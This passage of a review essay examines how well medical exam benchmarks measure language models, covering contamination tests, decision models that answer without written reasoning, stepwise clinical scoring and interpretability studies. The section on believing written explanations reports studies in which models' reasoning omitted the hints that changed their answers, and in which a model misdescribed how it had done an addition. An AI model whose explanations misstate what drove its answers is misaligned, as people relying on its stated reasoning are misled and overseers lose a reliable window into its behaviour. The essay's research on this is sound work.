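The two medically fine-tuned models, Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that two other medical models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and AlphaMed, did worse when the format changed, and attributes this to their training on multiple-choice questions.

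The study can't separate the effect of MedGemma's medical training from that of the underlying model, because it didn't include the Gemma models on which MedGemma is based. Two other results also make the evidence on MedGemma less clear. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small general model, lost 36.8 points, almost as many as MedGemma 27B, and MedGemma 4B's loss on MedBullets alone was about average.

The models may also have reasoned less without the options. The MedGemma models used only about 180 to 210 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) per open question, including the question itself. The other ten used 390 to 1,950. Qwen 3.5 9B used a reasoning mode on the multiple-choice questions, and its total fell from about 5,700 tokens per multiple-choice question to about 530 per open one. The three largest losses may partly reflect shorter reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal could test this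 by having every model reason at similar length in both formats.

### Recreating a question from its options

In the third setting, a model sees only the options and has to write the question they belong to. It succeeds if the grader decides that the new question tests the same knowledge as the original. Nananukul and Kejriwal use this as an indirect test of memory, because a model that has seen a question in training may associate it with its options. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

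They call a quarter "a substantial hit rate" because nobody could guess a specific clinical question by chance, but a model could reach about 25% without remembering the questions, since it doesn't have to guess the details. Suppose it sees the four diagnoses from the example about the man with tearing chest pain. It can infer that the question describes a patient with chest pain and asks for the diagnosis. If it then picks one of the four at random and describes a typical case, its question will have the right diagnosis a quarter of the time. Not every set of options makes the topic so obvious.

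Across the twelve models, reconstruction rates and multiple-choice accuracy had a correlation of 0.87. Contamination could explain this, because models that had memorised more questions would do better on both tasks. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that general capability would have the same effect, because a stronger model is also better at inferring a likely question. Their interval of 0.83 to 0.90 is too narrow because it reflects uncertainty about the questions but keeps the twelve models fixed. Treating the models as an independent sample gives an interval of about 0.59 to 0.96.

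Comparing each model's accuracy on questions it can and can't reconstruct is a better check. If its score depends heavily on memorised questions, its accuracy should be much lower on the ones it can't reconstruct.

| Model | Questions reconstructed (%) | Accuracy on these (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 93.2 | 88.6 |
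| MedGemma 27B | 17.9 | 92.8 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 13.8 | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Mean of all twelve | 18.0 | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct. If memory explained the whole difference between the last two columns, it would add 6 points to Qwen 3.7 Plus's score on 26.8% of the questions, which is 1.6 points on its overall score. For each of the other models, it would add less than two points overall.

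Even that small effect may not come from memory, because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal controlled for this by comparing different models on the same question. The odds of a right answer were only 1.07 times as high for models that had reconstructed the question as for models that had not, a difference chance could easily explain. The 7.4-point average gap therefore seems to come mostly from differences between questions.

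They also found that when only the larger of a developer's two models answered a question correctly, that model was less likely than usual to reconstruct the question. They take this as evidence that larger models' advantage doesn't come from familiarity with the questions. The evidence is weak, because the smaller model missed these questions, so they were probably harder, and harder questions are probably harder to reconstruct.

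Two further checks found little sign of exact recall. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 successful reconstructions and judged that 107 could be inferred from the answer options and textbook knowledge. None reproduced a distinctive detail of the original, but the prompt had discouraged such details. In the second, the models were given the first half of 180 questions to complete. On average, their text matched the original equally closely whether or not they were told which benchmark the question came from, and fewer than 1% of the completions matched it nearly word for word.

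These results make it unlikely that models owe most of their scores to stored copies of the questions, but they don't rule out memorisation. A model might give a memorised answer when shown a question, yet fail to reconstruct the question from its answer options. It may also have learned the answer from a discussion of the same case in different words. Newly written questions would be a useful control for the reconstruction test. If models could reconstruct a quarter of those too, the test would be measuring inference rather than memory.

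### Are the same questions hard for people and models?

If models answered exam questions much as people do, they should struggle with the questions that people find hard. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. For each question, it compared the share of candidates who answered correctly with the share of twelve model configurations that did. Six configurations were versions of GPT-5.2 and six were Claude 4.5 models, with different prompts or amounts of reasoning.

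The rank correlation between the two shares was 0.40 over 828 questions. The models' high scores limit how strong this correlation can be. All twelve configurations answered the same 668 questions correctly, so their results can't show which of those questions are harder.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what correlation to expect. They assumed that each question has a single difficulty, the same for people and models, and that models simply have more ability:

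> log odds that a model is right = log odds that a candidate is right + Δ

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and Δ is the models' advantage, which is the same for every question. This is a one-axis model because it places all the questions on one scale of difficulty. With an invented advantage of Δ = 3, it gives these results if the twelve models answer independently:

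| Candidates who are right (%) | Chance that one model is right (%) | Chance that all twelve are right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83 | 11 |
| 50 | 95 | 56 |
| 80 | 99 | 86 |

They chose Δ so that the simulated models had the same average score as the real ones, and ran the simulation 2,000 times. The expected correlation was 0.63, with 95% of simulations between 0.59 and 0.66. So the ceiling and chance alone would lower the correlation to well below 1, but not to 0.40. The real data also contained 147 questions that every configuration answered correctly but fewer than half of the candidates got right, compared with 51 expected from the simulation.

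The gap suggests that some things that make a question hard for people don't make it hard for models. For example, a model may have read an obscure fact many times, while a candidate may never have learned it. That would be a difference in knowledge, so the gap isn't evidence that models rely on exam tricks. Still, a model's score can't be interpreted in quite the same way as a candidate's. A right answer to a question that most candidates miss is evidence that a candidate is unusually strong, but many such questions are easy for models.

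Part of the gap may come from the choice of models. Configurations of the same model will often be right or wrong together, which produces more unanimous results and a noisier measure of difficulty than twelve unrelated models would. Repeating the study with one configuration from each of a dozen developers would help test this explanation. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also point out that they rejected only one statistical model of shared difficulty, in which the advantage is the same on every question.

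They also checked whether the models relied on exam shortcuts. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, nearly ten points above chance, and a program that also used ten other surface features did no better. But after adjusting for how hard the questions were for people, the models were no more accurate on the questions this program got right than on the rest. The models may have used subtler cues, but these simple ones don't explain their scores.

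When models made mistakes, they chose the wrong answer most common among candidates 64% of the time. The figure would have been 65% if they had chosen among the wrong answers in the same proportions as candidates did, so models and candidates seem to be drawn to similar wrong answers. The models also made more mistakes on questions that candidates found hard. Their average score was 72% on the hardest tenth of the questions and 100% on the easiest tenth.

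An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (Bean, Korgul and colleagues, 2023), compared models with people question by question. It used 874 questions from the Polish medical final exam, which about 8,000 people take at each sitting. In a later version, which tested models from 2024, correlations between pairs of leading models ranged from 0.39 to 0.58. Correlations between models and average human scores were lower, at 0.20 to 0.29.

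Those figures are not directly comparable with the Spanish 0.40, which García-Hidalgo and colleagues calculated by averaging over twelve configurations. A single model is either right or wrong on each question, which lowers its correlation with the human average. Both studies still found that how hard a question is for humans only partly predicts how hard it is for models. The Polish results also suggest that models from different developers share strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4o and Claude Opus were as similar to each other (0.58) as Llama 3 was to its successor, Llama 3.1.

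### Testing models on new questions

The Spanish exams are also evidence about memorisation. GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models came out before the exams took place, so GPT-5.2 is unlikely to have memorised the exact questions. In its best configuration, it answered 202 of the 203 questions on the medical exam correctly. García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution that the models may have seen similar questions from earlier years, but so have candidates who practise with old exams.

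A more systematic method is to write new questions that closely match an old benchmark and compare models' scores on both. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, the test of school arithmetic, adapting the idea from a 2019 study of image classifiers by Recht and colleagues. The new test, GSM1k, contains 1,205 problems written by people. To check that it was no harder than GSM8K, the researchers had people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. People solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K.

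They then plotted each model's score on the new problems against its score on the old ones. A model's point should lie near the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, if its skill carries over fully, and below it if the model has memorised old problems. Several families of models fell below the diagonal, by up to 8%, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. The gap also tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems (ρ = 0.6), which supports the idea that memorisation explains part of it.

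A model could fall below the diagonal and still be able to reason. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them. A strong enough model can solve both sets even if it has seen the old problems, so lying on the diagonal doesn't prove that a model never saw them.

If the new questions are harder than the old ones, even an uncontaminated model will fall below the diagonal. A regression of new scores on old ones shows how much lower models typically score, so the suspicious models are those well below the regression line. *ConStat* (2024) develops this idea into a formal test that compares a model with a set of reference models and allows the relation between old and new scores to be curved. The choice of reference models matters, because if all of them had memorised the old benchmark to the same extent, the line would shift down and none would stand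 out.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's scores allow a rough version of this test for medicine. MedBullets contains questions posted since April 2022, after MedQA's publication. For their fourteen models, the fitted line is MedBullets = 1.21 × MedQA − 28, with R² = 0.89. These are the two models furthest below the line and the two leaders on MedQA:

| Model | MedQA (%) | MedBullets (%) | MedBullets as the line predicts it (%) | Residual |
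|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 | 69.3 | 75.2 | −5.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 | 77.2 | 82.8 | −5.6 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 87.8 | 86.1 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 89.1 | 86.1 | +3.0 |

The two negative residuals are weak evidence of contamination. A MedBullets score based on 303 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so one or two of fourteen models will often be this far from the fitted line by chance. MedBullets questions are also harder and have been online long enough for current models to have seen them. The leading models' positive residuals give no sign that they memorised MedQA more than the others, but this test can't detect memorisation that all the models share.

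*LiveMedBench* adds new cases every week, so it can test each model on cases posted after that model's training data ended. Its 2,756 cases come from online medical communities, where patients or doctors asked for advice and verified physicians replied. Models write free-text answers, and another model grades them against criteria based on the physicians' replies.

Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on these newer cases than on the full set. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi-K2. The paper presents this as confirmation of "pervasive data contamination risks", but the newer cases may be harder or come from different specialties. That would lower most models' scores at once, so 32 drops out of 38 are much weaker evidence than 32 independent results would be. The drops also understate the gap between new and old cases, because the full set includes the new ones. If a quarter of the cases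 were new, Kimi-K2's score would be about 5.3 points lower on new cases than on old ones.

Outdated knowledge is another possible cause. To test this, the researchers gave six models cases from January 2026, with and without access to medical reference material. The models scored 3.7 points lower on average than on the full set without the material, and regained 2.7 of those points with it. This suggests that missing knowledge contributed to the drop, but the paper doesn't report how much the same material would have helped on older cases. The benefit also varied widely, with Qwen3-14B regaining its whole loss of almost seven points and GPT-5.2 regaining only 0.3 of 2.4.

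It would be better to compare models with different training cutoffs. A case from mid-2025 is new to a model whose training data ended in 2024, but might be in the data of a model whose training data ended in early 2026. If the second model's lead were unusually large on cases from between the two cutoffs, compared with its lead on both older and newer cases, the difficulty of the cases could not easily explain it. The model might have seen the cases, or its medical knowledge might be more up to date. Giving the models reference material could help to separate these explanations, since it should reduce an advantage from newer knowledge more than one from having seen the cases.

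## What happens between the question and the answer

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can suggest whether it has seen a question before, but not how it answers one it hasn't seen. Recall, exam technique, medical pattern matching and working through the case can all lead to the same multiple-choice answer. To tell them apart, researchers can stop a model from writing out its reasoning, score the steps it writes, or trace its internal computation.

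### Answering without writing anything down

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A decision model, also called a System 1 model after the psychologists' name for fast thinking, processes the case, question and options once and returns a probability for each option without writing any reasoning. Companies sell these models for decisions that must be made quickly and cheaply. Their scores also show how well a model can do on a medical exam without written reasoning.

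Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 decision models and 15 configurations of text-generating models on all 1,273 MedQA questions in October 2026, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. The best decision model scored 89.1% and the best text-generating model 96.9%. The decision models answered without reasoning, as did three of the text-generating configurations, which had the lowest scores in their group, 78% to 85%. The twelve configurations that reasoned all scored at least 89.6%, slightly above the best score without reasoning.

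These models also differ in size and training, so it is fairer to compare closely related models. Yang, Vrettos and colleagues (2026) identify the text-generating models that two of the decision models, Clef and Clef-flash, are based on in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine*. The last row below comes from their study and covers 100 questions. The other rows come from Freyer and colleagues and cover the whole test.

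| Models compared on MedQA | Without written reasoning (%) | With written reasoning (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off and on | 85.0 | 94.5 | 9.5 |
| Clef and Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8 | 94.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions and GPT-6 Luna | 89.1 | 94.2 | 5.1 |
| Clef-flash and Qwen3.5-9B | 72 | 92 | 20 |

The Kimi comparison is the cleanest because it uses one model with a setting changed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two versions of Luna share their parameters. For Clef and Clef-flash, Yang and colleagues also read the option probabilities from the base models without letting them reason. Over 20 tasks, the decision models and their base models did not differ significantly in accuracy. The gaps in the table therefore seem to come from the reasoning, not from a loss of accuracy when the developers turned a text-generating model into a decision model.

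Most MedQA questions evidently don't require written reasoning. Luna Decisions scored 89.1%, or about 85% after correcting for lucky guesses. The probabilities from JEV, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, also suggest this. JEV gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.90 on 877 questions and was wrong on only 15 of them. On the other 396, it was right 66% of the time. If reasoning helps mainly on those 396, MedQA would resemble the mix of easy and hard cases that doctors face, where recognition is enough for most and analysis helps with the rest. Freyer and colleagues have published their results for each question, so anyone could check this.

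The gap also suggests that written reasoning helps when a model has medical facts to reason with. If reasoning mostly helped models apply exam technique, such as comparing how specific the options are, it should have helped on the Glianorex questions too, but DeepSeek-V3 gained almost nothing there from reasoning step by step. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has run the same model on both tests with reasoning on and off.

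More reasoning doesn't always help. When Freyer and colleagues raised the effort setting on three models that were already reasoning, scores changed by +1.0, −0.9 and +1.3 points, none of them significant. Training a model to reason can have a larger effect. HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1, whose developers trained them to reason about medical questions, gained 8 to 21 points on MedQA in Ren and colleagues' tests. Their training also contained medical content, so we can't attribute all of those gains to reasoning.

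### Which medical tasks need reasoning?

Yang and colleagues tested four decision models on 86 tasks, including exams, reports and scans, and compared three of them with related text-generating models on 32 of the tasks. The text-generating models led by only 3 to 5 points on average. For Clef and Clef-flash, the lead grew to 11 and 15 points on five tasks that called for clinical judgement. Yang and colleagues suggest that decision models lack the intermediate steps needed to weigh several findings together.

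The individual results make that explanation less convincing. Each figure below is the text-generating model's lead in balanced accuracy, which weights every possible answer equally, regardless of how often it is the correct one.

| Task | Lead over Clef (points) | Lead over Clef-flash (points) | Lead over Luna Decisions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Diagnosis from a case | 6 | 17 | 11 |
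| Classifying genetic variants | 33 | 30 | −3 |
| Eligibility for a clinical trial | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Level of suicide risk | 14 | 25 | 7 |
| Mean of the five | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| MedQA | 8 | 20 | 7 |

Much of the average for the two Clef models comes from genetic variants, a task with an official points system, where writing down a running total would help. Luna shows no larger gap on clinical judgement than elsewhere. Reasoning also did little for triage. Nurses gave patients the right level of urgency 85% of the time and the best decision model 56%, but the text-generating models, which could write out their thoughts, were hardly better than the decision models.

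For two of the three pairs, reasoning improved scores more on MedQA than on the clinical tasks. This counts against the view that exam questions test simple recall and that reasoning matters mainly in clinical tasks. With 100 cases per task, and only 50 for Clef, most of the individual differences are uncertain.

A much simpler design shows how well a system can answer by association alone. In Mantha's *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026), a language model turns the question into a list of numbers and does the same for each option separately. Two small networks, trained on 134,416 MedMCQA questions, then adjust these lists so that questions lie close to their correct answers, and the system picks the closest option. It never processes the options together, so it can't choose an option because it differs from the others.

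The best version got 46.0% of the test questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A program that ignored the question and chose the option that had most often been correct in the training set got 28.1%. Mantha also paired questions with the options of other questions, and accuracy fell to chance, so the system was using the question. It got only 34.9% right when the question asked for an exception, such as which drug is *not* a treatment, compared with 48.7% for other questions. The option most closely associated with the topic is usually wrong in questions that ask for an exception.

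The best text-generating model in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study scored 83.8% on MedMCQA. Matching questions to answers by similarity therefore produces scores far below current ones, at least with the fairly small language models that Mantha used. Larger models might do better, since accuracy rose from 41.7% with Mantha's smallest model to 46.0% with the largest.

A decision model isn't limited to such associations, because it can compare the options and pass information through dozens of layers before it answers. Something like a chain of inference could take place in those layers without appearing in any text. If a model answers a question correctly without writing out its reasoning, that is evidence that the question doesn't require written steps, but the model may still have taken unwritten ones.

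### Scoring one stage at a time

When a model writes down its work, researchers can grade each stage. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went from the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far) to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. The models were strongest on final diagnosis and weakest on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

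Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers" where doctors keep several possibilities open. If so, that would be strong evidence that the models aren't reasoning clinically, because a model that reaches the right diagnosis without a sensible list of candidates probably hasn't tested hypotheses against each other.

The scoring makes the failure look worse than it was. A model passed a differential question only if it selected every correct condition and no incorrect one. A model that judged each condition correctly 85% of the time would get a list of ten entirely right only about 20% of the time. On the study's measure of accuracy, which apparently gives partial credit, models scored 21 points lower on differential questions than on final diagnosis. A failed question also doesn't show whether the model listed too few conditions or too many, and only listing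 too few would support the idea of premature collapse.

The early stage is harder for everyone because there is less information. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, a 2025 study of 104 difficult cases, Claude 3 Opus found the main diagnosis in 42% of cases from the history and examination and in 55% once it had basic test results. Rao and colleagues didn't test doctors, so we can't tell whether the models' drop was unusual. When Brodeur and colleagues compared o1 with physicians, its lead was largest at the earliest stage. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered some of the models' scores.

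They combine the five stages into one score, PrIME-LLM, by plotting a model's accuracies on five axes and measuring the area of the shape. The area of each triangle between neighbouring axes is proportional to the product of the two accuracies, so the score is

> PrIME-LLM = (*s*₁*s*₂ + *s*₂*s*₃ + *s*₃*s*₄ + *s*₄*s*₅ + *s*₅*s*₁) / 5

The score adds little information to plain accuracy, since the two measures rank the models almost identically (ρ = 0.98). Rao and colleagues recommend it partly because it separates models more widely, but squaring accuracy has nearly the same effect. A model with the same accuracy at every stage gets a score equal to that accuracy squared. Squaring the models' overall accuracies of 0.81 to 0.90 gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the reported range of 0.64 to 0.78. The score would also change if someone drew the axes in a different order.

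Brodeur and colleagues' test of patient management, on which o1-preview far outscored physicians, used a scoring rule with the opposite bias. allenlimd's blog critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the test gave points for each of 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary ones. A model that lists everything does well under that rule and fails under Rao and colleagues' rule. Differences in scoring may therefore explain part of the contrast between "superhuman" and "not ready".

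### Finding the evidence and using it

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, graded answers in smaller steps. Physicians broke each ideal answer into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a published source. All ten models scored at least 97% on multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines. They scored 29% to 66% on written scenarios that stated the problem, and 18% to 45% on real laboratory reports that didn't state it.

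One of the reports concerned a patient with fatty liver disease. The model had to pick out the relevant results, calculate an index of liver scarring, find the guideline rule for interpreting it, apply that rule to the patient and recommend what to do. Across all the laboratory reports, the models' average scores by stage were:

| Stage | Mean score (%) |
|---|---|
| Identifying the clinical information | 77 |
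| Calculating | 39 |
| Stating the relevant rule and its source | 17 |
| Applying the rule to the patient | 37 |
| Making a recommendation | 16 |

This looks like a failure to use knowledge the models have, since they could answer nearly all the guideline questions. But those questions offered options, unlike the laboratory reports. The scores also depend on how much a model writes. Two of the models scored higher when Zhao and colleagues asked them for more detailed answers. A doctor who wrote a short, sensible plan without naming a guideline would also lose points.

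Every model scored higher on applying rules than on stating them with a source, so the steps a model writes out are not always the ones its answer depends on. Missing citations alone may explain some of the difference, and the physicians who checked the grading often disagreed about whether an answer had applied the evidence properly.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

The script concordance test examines a single step, which is how a new finding changes a doctor's opinion. It is based on the theory of illness scripts. *Script Concordance Tests* (2008) explains that, under this theory, clinicians constantly judge how each new piece of information affects their current hypothesis. A question might say that you suspect an aortic dissection and then learn that the patient's blood pressure is the same in both arms. You choose whether this makes a dissection much less likely, less likely,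 neither less nor more likely, more likely or much more likely.

There is no single right answer, so the usual method gives full credit for the choice most experts made and partial credit for choices fewer experts made. If six of ten experts chose "less likely", three chose "neither" and one chose "much less likely", those answers would earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

Liam McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to language models in *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. The best of ten models scored 67.8%, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. The models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students but worse than senior residents and experts. The same generation of models would have looked like experts if judged by MedQA scores.

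The models treated irrelevant details as important roughly 90% of the time. We might expect this from a model that had learned from exam questions, because exam writers rarely include a detail that doesn't matter. The result is some of the better evidence that exam habits affect how models handle medical information, although a general tendency to find something to say about any detail would produce the same result.

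Reasoning training didn't reliably help. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length, scored below GPT-4o, which doesn't, although o1-preview does better on other medical tests. That is only one pair of models, and both are now old. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the poor results to overconfidence. A model that chose "much less likely" where the experts chose "less likely" would lose points even though it got the direction right. Scoring direction and strength separately would show how much of the gap comes from misunderstanding the finding and how much from using the scale differently.

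### Can we believe the written explanation?

When we score a model's reasoning steps, we assume that they affected its answer. We can test this by having the model answer without them. Kimi K2.5 got 121 fewer MedQA questions right when it couldn't reason, so its reasoning must have contributed to some of its correct answers. But even when reasoning helps, the written steps can leave out what decided the answer.

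In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning included the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

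The questions came from general and scientific tests rather than specifically medical ones, but the finding matters for medical tests too. A model that chose an answer because it was the most specific option might still write a paragraph about the patient's symptoms. Someone relying on its explanations would then underestimate how often it uses exam technique. The study doesn't show that explanations are usually wrong, because a hint is easier to use without mentioning it than a long calculation is to do without writing it down.

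Medical researchers could adapt the method by planting a misleading remark in a case, for example that a colleague suspects a heart attack. They could also alter one step of a model's reasoning, perhaps by changing a laboratory value, and let the model continue. If the change should have altered the final answer but didn't, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

### Looking inside the model

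In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic avoided the problem of unreliable explanations by examining the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They trained a stand-in for parts of the network that breaks its activity down into features, each of which tends to be active when the text involves a particular concept. They could then trace which features activated which others on the way to an answer.

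One prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Neither the prompt nor the answer named pre-eclampsia.

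Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer roughly as follows:

1. Features for the pregnancy and for the individual findings became active.
2. Together, these activated features for pre-eclampsia and, more weakly, for alternatives such as gallbladder disease.
3. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including visual problems and protein in the urine.
4. The features for visual problems led to the answer.

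To check that the model was using the unnamed diagnosis, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features and ran the prompt again. It then suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would make sense for gallbladder disease. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation or a written explanation, because they changed the supposed cause and the answer changed as their account predicted.

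In this case, the model used the findings to reach a diagnosis and the diagnosis to choose a useful question before it began writing its answer. It had no answer options to exploit. The process resembles a doctor's use of an illness script. It also shows that a model can take intermediate steps without writing out its reasoning.

It doesn't show that the model understood why pre-eclampsia causes those signs. The case was fairly typical, so links learned from many descriptions of the disease would be enough to explain the result. A harder test would be a patient whose findings pointed to one disease except for a single detail that ruled it out. Researchers could then see whether the model missed that detail or detected it but gave the other findings more weight.

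The same study gives another reason to distrust models' explanations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, it used one pathway to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out the last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method children learn at school, rather than what it had done.

We can't learn how models generally answer MedQA from a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their examples show that certain mechanisms exist, not that they are typical, and that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in also captures only part of what the network does. A model could use an internal diagnosis on this case and an exam cue on the next. To estimate how often it does each, researchers would have to trace and intervene on its computation for a random sample of exam questions,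 including some it gets wrong.
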